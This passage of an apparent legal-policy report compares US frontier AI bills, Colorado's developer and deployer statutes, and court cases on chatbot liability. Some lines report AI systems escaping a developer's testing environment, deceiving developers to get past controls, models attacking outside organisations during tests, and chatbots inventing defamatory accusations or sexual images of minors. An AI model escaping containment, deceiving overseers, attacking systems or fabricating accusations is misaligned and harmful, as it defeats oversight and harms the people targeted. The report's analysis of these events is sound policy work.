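| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
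| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously and report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, which could be weak, while a licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

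The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's size, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also displace state rules on the same subjects. An official could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

### One company under each law

Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a language model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. In the last 36 months, the company earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI.

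The model's training compute totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold, but pre-training alone falls short of it. The company is a frontier developer in California only because SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning. Its status would have been less clear under SB 1047. That bill's fine-tuning rule applied to models that were already covered, and this model was not covered after pre-training, so a court would have had to decide whether reinforcement learning was part of the training.

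Even if the company earned all $60 million in one calendar year, its revenue would be far below SB 53's $500 million threshold. It is therefore a frontier developer, but not a large one, in California, New York and Illinois. Before it releases a model, it must publish a short report listing the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to produce a safety framework, a summary of its risk assessments or, in Illinois, an audit.

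Under the FRONTIER Act the same company is a large frontier developer. It meets both the $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending thresholds, so it would have to write and publish a framework, have it audited every year and register with the Commerce Department. The federal revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold. New York's original act would probably have put the company in its upper class too, since that class was based on compute costs, and a company with a $1.2 billion AI budget has very likely spent $100 million of it on training compute.

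Revenue doesn't affect this classification in the EU. The company's model used eleven times the 10^25 FLOP threshold for training compute, so the company would normally owe the full duties for models with systemic risk if it offered the model there.

The duties attached to the label also differ between texts. In the three states, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill does not have. Erin Houchin of Indiana, the week she and the other sponsors introduced the bill, complained that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. If nobody was hurt, the state definitions would cover such an event only in narrower circumstances, for example if the model had deceived its developer to get past the controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

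### Measuring risk by training compute

SB 53 lists qualities that its reviewers should look for in any revised definition. Companies should be able to tell before training whether it will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. Compute does well on the first two. A cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second, the size SB 1047 used for its rules on data centres, needs at least 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days at full speed, to reach 10^26, so a company would know in advance that it was planning such a run. Compute does less well on the third, because outsiders can see chips and electricity bills but depend on the developer for a particular model's total.

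A compute threshold also applies before anyone has used the model, whereas abilities can be tested only after training, and a threshold based on harm applies later still. Because compute is expensive, a compute threshold exempts universities and small firms without requiring paperwork from them.

A fixed compute threshold, however, corresponds to greater ability as training becomes more efficient. If better data and methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in October 2026. A company could then build an equally capable model with an eighth of the threshold compute and have no obligations under the state laws. Some estimates for language models put the halving time at well under a year.

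Some of a model's ability also comes from computation after training. Reasoning models improve their answers by generating long chains of intermediate text. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes a million tokens about one problem uses about 2 × 10^17 operations. That is one 500-millionth of the threshold, and it does not count toward the threshold because it is not training. SB 53 counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way, but not the computation the model uses when it reasons.

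Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold. New York's first act covered it, but the amended act doesn't mention it. The FRONTIER Act addresses it only in emergencies, when a suspension order against one model would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

The number of models above the 10^26 threshold is rising. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) puts only a handful above it in mid-2026 and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by mid-2025.

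The threshold is therefore becoming both too wide and too narrow. In 2024 it covered models that did not exist yet. It now covers roughly the leading models, and by 2030 it may cover ordinary large ones.

A more recent executive order on "frontier models" sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, according to Crowell & Moring. This definition can keep up with the technology, but a company cannot work out in advance whether it applies.

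### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed regulating the large companies that build the most capable models, identified by something like their total spending on AI research and development. They argued that thresholds for individual models go out of date and that much of the danger lies in how a company behaves overall. Weak security can let someone steal a model that no law has yet classified, and a company can misuse an unreleased model internally. Financial regulators already take a similar approach, supervising banks as institutions as well as looking at individual loans.

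A small company might build something dangerous, but this objection counts against both kinds of trigger, because a compute threshold misses small companies too. SB 53 acknowledges this in its finding about smaller developers. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would address the objection better, if people could agree on how to test them.

A more serious problem is that spending is a poor guide to what a company builds. A carmaker could spend billions on self-driving software, or a retailer on product recommendations, without building anything close to a model that could help someone make a weapon. Spending thresholds also go out of date, because each year a billion dollars buys more compute and more companies have that much to spend. Companies also have some freedom over what they call research and where they book it. The FRONTIER Act defines spending broadly and includes affiliates,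 which seems designed to limit that freedom.

The bill combines the two approaches. A company enters the category by training a large enough foundation model, and its size then determines most of its duties. One of the sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, praised the bill in nearly Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms, for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Many of the duties also concern the whole company, including its governance, internal use of models and registration.

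The compute threshold probably excludes very few companies in the upper tiers. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million. At that price, $1 billion buys 10^27 operations, so a company that spent even a modest share of it on one general model would cross the threshold. The threshold and the definition of a foundation model together mostly serve to exclude carmakers and retailers, whose inclusion is the best objection to a pure spending test. They would still do so if the threshold were considerably higher or lower.

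The revenue test is harder to defend. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would have only the lowest tier's duties. A spending test alone would cover it. Trahan's summary doesn't explain why a company must meet both tests. The sponsors may have wanted to spare companies that could not afford an audit, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI usually can.

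In 2025, California had already reserved its heavier duties for companies above a revenue threshold. Since then, American drafters have repeated the compute threshold of 10^26 operations without debate and argued mainly over the dollar amounts. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a company that crossed the compute threshold would have to provide a report with each model and give prompt notice of serious incidents, but whether it was audited would depend on its revenue and spending.

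## Developer and deployer in Colorado and other states, 2024–2026

The frontier laws would not help the rejected job applicant, because neither the software firm nor the retailer trains models at the scale those laws cover. Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law covering cases like hers. The law put duties on "developers", who make AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Two years later the legislature kept those two roles but replaced most of the law's other provisions.

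### A duty of care that nobody enforced

In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed the first act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, homes, loans or health care. The act required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact by age, race and other protected characteristics.

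Governor Polis told legislators that he was signing the law with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, the National Law Review reported. In a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to improve it but could not agree on how developers and deployers should share liability. They only delayed its effective date to 30 June 2026. According to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), the delay did not change the law's duties.

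On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general. Its six constitutional claims, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, rest on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act would make developers abandon objectivity in favour of the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities but exempted discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity. The exemption in the act is narrower than that, covering only systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants.

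No judge has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April the court approved an agreement that suspended enforcement of the act and of any replacement passed in the same session. The suspension covers anything a company does until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and by mid-November it had not done so.

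The replacement followed quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* dates the bill to 1 May, its passage to 12 May and the governor's signature to 14 May. Legislators had been working on a rewrite since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), so the lawsuit did not start the effort, though it may have hurried them.

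As worded, the new act repeals the 2024 act only from 1 January 2027, so the 2024 duties may formally have applied for the second half of 2026. However, only the attorney general could enforce them, and the court order prevented that. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reasonably calls the first act "never implemented".

### The two statutes compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system". It regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which processes personal data to generate output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. An ADMT is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision.

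| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Develops an AI system, or intentionally and substantially modifies one | Develops or sells a covered ADMT, develops a component meant for one, or modifies an ADMT so that it becomes covered |
| Deployer | Uses a high-risk AI system | Deploys a covered ADMT |
| Trigger | AI output assists a consequential decision and could alter the outcome | ADMT output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
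| Preventing discrimination | Both roles must take reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer's other duties | Document uses, limits and bias testing; publish a summary; report discrimination risks to the attorney general | Document uses, data categories and known limits; notify deployers of material updates |
| Deployer's other duties | Risk management programme, yearly impact assessment, notice, reasons, correction, appeal | Notice, explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction, human review where commercially reasonable |
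| Liability | Attorney general enforces; no rule on sharing liability | Attorney general enforces these duties; in discrimination suits under other state laws, courts divide fault between the roles |

The definition of a deployer changed only in what is deployed. The definition of a developer grew longer, mainly because legislators wanted to exclude companies far removed from the decision. The model company in the hiring example counts as a developer only if it made its model as a component for this kind of tool and knew that someone had built it into one. The 2026 act also excludes general chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, if a usage policy forbids such use. A company's classification therefore depends heavily on its terms of use, as it did under the exception France proposed for the EU in 2022.

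Under the 2024 act, the software firm would have had to tell the retailer how it had tested its tool for discrimination, and the retailer would have had to assess the tool every year. Some deployers with fewer than fifty employees were exempt. Under the 2026 act, neither company has to check for age bias before the retailer uses the tool on applicants. The retailer can give advance notice with a prominent link near its application form. After rejecting the applicant, it must explain what part the tool played. She can ask for human review and correct a factual error in her data, but she can't correct her score.

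The software firm must still disclose its tool's limits, but only the "known" ones. The 2024 act also covered "reasonably foreseeable" limits, so a firm could not excuse itself by saying it had never tested for age bias. The new liability rule partly makes up for the narrower duty, because a court dividing fault between the two companies could count a failure to test against the software firm.

Neither act creates joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect her whole award from either company. A bill in the 2025 special session had proposed it. Suppose she wins $100,000 under Colorado's discrimination law and the court puts 40 percent of the fault on the software firm, which then goes bankrupt. The retailer would owe the full $100,000 under joint and several liability, but she would lose $40,000 if liability were split strictly by fault. Under the 2026 act, existing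 law determines which rule applies.

A developer shares the fault only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the retailer had used scheduling software to rank applicants, it alone would be at fault. The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay discrimination damages for the other's own conduct. Without that rule, the company with more bargaining power could have used the contract to undo the division of fault. Holland & Knight (2026) says the change calls for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

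The legislature expected little enforcement. It gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

### Rules for the companies in between

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and the drafts already go beyond the two roles of developer and deployer. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft added a "midstream developer", which must obtain documentation from its supplier and pass it on to the next company. The department also asked how to define an "ADMT vendor" that operates a tool on a deployer's behalf.

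Business and consumer groups disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Under an interim draft of 6 October, the state would presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since the presumption would cover a recruiter who reached the same view independently. That is true, but the recruiter's employer can rebut the presumption and holds the evidence to do so, whereas the applicant cannot learn what the recruiter was thinking. Crenshaw's complaint that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs is harder to answer. EPIC and two consumer groups called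 for stronger rules.

### Where the two words came from

The 2024 act borrowed heavily from Europe. Its definition of an AI system is close to the EU's, and its exemptions for "a narrow procedural task" and for tools that detect deviations from earlier decisions follow the EU AI Act almost word for word. MSK's *Colorado Adopts Comprehensive AI Act Imposing Broad Disclosure Requirements* (2024) compared the two laws' risk-based approaches. But Colorado used "developer" where the EU uses "provider", and the American pairing of "developer" with "deployer" was not copied from Europe. A California bill on automated decision tools, AB 331, used both terms in January 2023, five months before the European Parliament adopted "deployer". The bill failed, but a Connecticut bill used the pair again, and Colorado's drafters followed Connecticut's closely.

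Data protection law supplied an older model for dividing duties between two companies. Since 1995 EU law has distinguished a "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Colorado adopted the same distinction in its 2021 privacy act. In the hiring example, the retailer is the controller of the applicants' data, and the software firm is a processor if it runs the tool on its own servers for the retailer. A deployer resembles a controller because both deal with the individual and must answer requests, the deployer about the decision and the controller about the data.

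The resemblance between developers and processors is weaker. A processor follows its customer's instructions, while a developer designs its product before it has a customer and then tells the customer how to use it. The privacy model therefore better explains why legislators defined a pair of roles than which duties they gave developers.

The 2026 act moved closer to privacy law. It takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from the 2021 privacy act, and its right of correction also refers to that act. Because the privacy act doesn't count job applicants as consumers, the drafters had to add them and switch off several exceptions. Anyone who amends the privacy definitions in future will have to check the effect on hiring tools.

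In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, which defined the two roles much as Colorado had and would have imposed a duty of reasonable care. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden smaller firms and start-ups in particular.

Like Colorado, Texas scaled back its AI legislation, but it did so before passing the law, not after. The first draft, in late 2024, resembled Colorado's act and put a duty of care on developers and deployers. The version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 still defines "developer" and "deployer", but mainly forbids a short list of intentional wrongs, including developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the hiring tool marked the applicant down by accident, neither company would have broken the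 Texas act.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, divides "AI business operators" into those that develop and provide AI and those that use it to offer products or services. Translators sometimes call the second group "deployers", but the Korean wording follows neither Colorado nor data protection law, and it divides companies at a different point. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model belongs in the second group, while a retailer that uses the tool to hire is probably only a "user", because it offers nobody an AI product. The Korean act also defines the people affected by AI, whom the EU AI Act covers without defining.

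### Why the pair survived

Switching costs are unlikely to explain why the terms "developer" and "deployer" survived. Companies knew from 2024 that the first act might change, its starting date moved, and the attorney general never enforced it. Some firms surely prepared, but no court had interpreted the two terms and no regulator had built a practice around them. The legislature also discarded most of the rest of the act, which was just as old, in two weeks.

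One reason to keep the roles is that they describe how businesses work. One company usually makes a hiring tool and another uses it, and each knows things that the other doesn't. Legislators' choices fit this explanation. Texas, under a Republican governor, and Colorado, under a Democratic one, both kept the two roles while removing duties. For chatbots, which one company often both builds and runs for the public, Colorado passed a separate act in 2026 that places its duties on "operators", according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Its legislators evidently felt free to use another word when the work was divided differently.

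However, the division of work doesn't require a law to name both sides. Illinois amended its human rights act in 2024 to cover hiring tools and put the duties on the "employer". California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply to a "business" as its privacy law defines one, so they don't cover many small retailers. Both states could regulate the retailer without creating a new legal role, but they largely gave up a direct claim on the software firm, which often knows the most about the tool.

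Bargaining probably matters as well. Software companies wanted liability to stop at the uses they had advertised, and the businesses that buy their tools wanted the makers to share it. They mainly disagreed about how to divide responsibility, so any settlement needed a name for each side. Organised groups therefore have an interest in the developer and deployer categories, but that interest existed before either act and does not come from compliance spending.

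The 2026 act will create more of the compliance costs that were missing. From January 2027, developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, and many will have to renegotiate their contracts to account for the new rule on fault. Even if the court delays enforcement, a company that waits for the ruling before keeping records may have none when enforcement begins.

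## Intermediary, publisher or product maker: courts and bills, 2023–2026

Colorado's two roles fit cases where one company makes a tool and another uses it to decide something about a third person. With a public chatbot, one company usually both makes and runs it, and any harm comes mostly from the words it generates. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American and European law already had three categories that could apply to such a company. It could be an intermediary that passes on other people's information, a publisher liable for libels in its own text, or a manufacturer liable when a defective product injures someone. Courts have tried applying all three since 2023, and several bills would set the category by statute.

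### Who provides a chatbot's answer

A company that runs a chatbot clearly offers an interactive computer service, so Section 230 protects it if somebody else provided the answer. It loses the protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the answer. The company can argue that the answer came from the user, whose prompt set the subject, or from the people who wrote the training text. Under the test from the Roommates.com case, responsibility falls on whoever contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and the result depends on what the user requested.

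| What the user asks for | What the chatbot generates | Who supplied the unlawful part |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in a libel the user has written | The same libel, correctly spelled | The user |
| Quote what a website wrote about a man | The website's false accusation, word for word | The website |
| Write a news story in which my neighbour is a thief | The user's accusation, with invented dates and witnesses | The user and the company |
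| What has this man been accused of? | An embezzlement that never happened | The company |

Section 230 probably covers the first two answers. In the last one, the user asked a neutral question and no earlier author had made the accusation, so only the company can be the accusation's provider. The third answer is a hard case. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, suggests that courts may treat the model and its users as "some kind of co-creators". On a plain reading of the statute's words "in part", though, the company would then have no immunity for the details it added.

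Companies could also claim that a chatbot merely remixes what others wrote. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that this defense should fail whenever the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot generated it. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes a better case for immunity, based on rulings that recommending a post is part of publishing it and that content-neutral tools do not make a platform an author. But those rulings concerned posts that other people had already written.

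The model itself might be the other provider, but the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and the law does not yet recognise a model as either. If a court accepted this argument, someone libelled by a model's invented claim would have nobody to sue, since a model has no money and can't appear in court. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, warned in 2023 that immunity for AI libels would leave victims with no recourse.

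Most people who have commented on the question doubt that Section 230 immunity covers AI-generated content. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and assumed for the sake of argument that Section 230 did not protect it. The Court's ruling did not mention the point. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, told The Washington Post the same year that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden agreed.

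The scholar Matt Perault predicted in early 2023 that courts would treat ChatGPT as a content provider, and worried that the resulting lawsuits would deter companies from offering such tools. Around the same time, Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, partly because its output depends on what users type. She has since changed her mind. Reason quotes her describing chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators.

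### A defence that companies rarely raise

According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), no court had ruled by October 2025 on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. One reason is that the companies had not asked courts to decide the question. Character.AI did not claim the immunity when a mother sued it over her son's suicide, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that this amounted to recognising that the defence was probably not valid. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the first American libel case about ChatGPT to reach judgment.

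*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, offers a tactical reason for AI companies not to claim Section 230 immunity. The companies would like protection under both Section 230 and the First Amendment, but a court asked to apply Section 230 might decide that a model's output is not speech at all, and they would lose both protections. A simpler explanation is that a company claiming Section 230 must argue that the words came from somebody else, which is hard to reconcile with claiming them as its own protected expression. The Third Circuit had already used TikTok's free speech rights as a reason to deny it Section 230 immunity.

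The clearest ruling so far came in *Bouck v. Meta* on 24 March 2026, when Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Investors had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. The swindlers had advertised it on Facebook and Instagram with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new promotional text and images from an advertiser's message. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that the tool would not have produced the false promises without the swindlers' prompting, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

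Seeborg dismissed the similar class action described earlier, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The two rulings show that courts can apply the existing test to generative AI without any change to the statute. Under these rulings, Meta was an intermediary when it distributed the swindlers' text and a content provider when it wrote some of the text itself.

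The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 but still lost. In June Seeborg held that if Meta had made the false statements, the case was about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Another California judge adopted the same reasoning in July.

*Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on the investors' allegations, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) cites it and *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier California case about fraudulent advertisements, as signs that judges are more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity early in a case when an AI tool helped make the content. A harder test may come from a lawsuit that three Tennessee teenagers filed against xAI in March 2026, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into sexual images (Miller,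 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). Users presumably supplied the photographs and asked for the result, but the model created the sexual depiction that makes such an image unlawful, so *Bouck* would count against xAI.

### The company as publisher

If Section 230 does not apply, an American libel claim still has to satisfy the ordinary law of defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated, in a summary of a lawsuit generated for a journalist, that he had embezzled money. On 19 May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, two of the grounds were that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as a statement of fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed it had not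 been negligent or malicious. The journalist had not believed the accusation either.

Google relied heavily on *Walters* when the filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. Starbuck listed 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented guilty plea over a shooting. Google did not argue that any of the outputs was true, and Section 230 was not among its three grounds for dismissal. A Delaware Superior Court judge rejected all three grounds on 24 July in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

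Judge Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly by its timing. The Georgia court had evidence about what warnings the journalist saw and how he understood the answer, while Starbuck's case had only just begun. Delaware also requires only that a claim be possible, a lower bar than the federal one. Under that standard, she accepted the allegation that Google's AI had reported giving false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of habitually making things up and also rely on that report. The objection seems right, since a language model does not ordinarily have access to its own usage records, but Google will need evidence to prove it.

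Starbuck also alleged that he had sent written complaints to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all the listed outputs. As a public figure, he must show that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were, and a prior complaint is the obvious way to show that. For public figures, defamation law may therefore impose on AI companies something like the duty to act on notice that *Zeran* removed for users' posts.

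*Walters* reached the opposite conclusion on warnings. If a general notice that answers may be wrong always prevented readers from taking them as fact, no company that displayed one could be liable for libel over its chatbot's answers. Yet companies sell chatbots as a source of information, and people use them for that. The ruling is easier to defend on its facts, because one journalist checked the answer and passed it to nobody who believed it.

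A third case may produce a jury verdict. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims that false AI-generated statements in Google's search results cost it $24.7 million in 2024. Google tried to move the suit from state to federal court, but a federal judge found in January that Google had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors.

### Munich and Berlin disagree

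German courts faced the same question through Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme" returned an overview saying that the company was known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. Google's own search box had suggested adding "fraud scheme" to the search. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

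Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites and had to act only on notice of an obvious violation. It also claimed the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosts. The judges held that the overview was Google's own content. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, they reasoned that the overview was a structured, self-contained answer produced by technology that Google alone controlled. They also found that some of its claims, including links between the publisher and other companies, appeared in none of the pages it cited. German courts had relaxed the rules for search engines because nobody could find their way around the internet without them, but the judges said people can use it perfectly well without overviews.

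The court's reasoning is also relevant to Volokh's worry about a victim with nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had not made the false connections. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a subtle falsehood that appeared only in the overview. The court also rejected Google's defence that the text was labelled as AI-generated and that users could check the links. German media law protects people from false headlines even when the article below corrects them, and the judges applied the same idea to readers who stop at the overview. A year earlier, a Georgia court had given such warnings far more weight.

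Four days later a regional court in Berlin took a different view in a trademark dispute (LG Berlin II, 2026). The claimant had argued, much as the Munich judges had, that the search company controlled the algorithms and created new content of its own. The Berlin court disagreed, finding that users understand the answers as summaries of other websites and that the company supplies only the technical framework. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because it is closer to the traditional distinction between authors and intermediaries, and fears that the Munich approach would lead companies to remove too much.

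The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A trademark owner has to show that the company used the mark in its own commercial communication, and a reader who sees a brand name in a summary may well not see it as the search company's advertising. A false accusation that appears in no source raises a different question. A summary that matches what other websites claim could still count as an intermediary's work under both rulings.

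Neither court has settled the question. The Munich decision is only a preliminary injunction, and Connor reports that Google told Deutsche Welle it would appeal. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but found that the overview in that case was not false in context.

### The chatbot as a product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product under product liability law where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages.

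The complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure to the app, and the judge held that Google could also be liable, as the maker of a component, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. This matters for suppliers because a company that only provided the model might escape liability under defamation law, having published nothing.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge declined to accept this at that stage because they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She left the question open, and a reader's right to receive information may protect the output even if a machine produced it.

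The facts of Garcia's claim made a narrow view of product liability hard to accept. Seven months after the *Garcia* ruling, the Hangzhou court refused to call a chatbot a product, but its case concerned a wrong answer about a campus, and the claimant had lost nothing. Both were first-instance rulings, and no appeals court reviewed either. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families, so no American appeals court will use *Garcia* to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

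The next opportunity is the litigation against OpenAI. A San Francisco court is hearing twelve suits together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The request for consolidation described eight of them, five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the case of the 16-year-old, Adam Raine, OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and other help more than a hundred times, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

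Early orders elsewhere have not settled which category AI developers belong in. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself, but he was deciding only whether the state cases made the federal one unnecessary (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

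Product law works well for some of these complaints. A missing age check or a memory feature that keeps a distressed user talking is a design choice, and a court can judge it without reading the conversation, as the Ninth Circuit did with Snapchat's speed filter. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that most courts have assessed chatbots feature by feature, though at least one treated an entire chatbot as a product.

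Separating design from content works less well when the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote. On a social network, design and content come from different people, but a chatbot's developer changes the design by changing the words the model tends to produce, for instance by training it to be affectionate or to agree with users. A jury asked whether that training was defective will have to decide what a chatbot should write, which makes the free speech defence much more serious. Judges could limit product claims to injuries that a safer design would have prevented across many conversations, and leave claims over a single false statement to defamation law.

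### An agent is a tool under hacking law

Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not allowed on its site, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the assistant continued to access it. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected that order, because the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word refers to a person. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by Techdirt, and treated the user as the person accessing the site.

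The result makes sense for ordinary shopping errands, since a company does not enter a website merely because a customer uses its software there. It gives less guidance when no customer asked for the access. Techdirt draws a comparison with the Morris worm of 1988, whose author the courts convicted because he had released the program himself. In the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models attacked outside organisations during tests, with no customer involved. But the hacking statute requires intent, and nobody at either company seems to have decided to break in.

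The ruling interprets a single word in one statute, so it doesn't decide who is liable when an agent causes harm by accident. But it fits poorly with the theory that a chatbot could be a separate content provider under Section 230, because if the software is only a tool, whatever it writes or does must be attributed to some person or company.

Customers have already used the ordinary rules on companies and their representatives to challenge what a chatbot told them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

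### Bills that would choose for the courts

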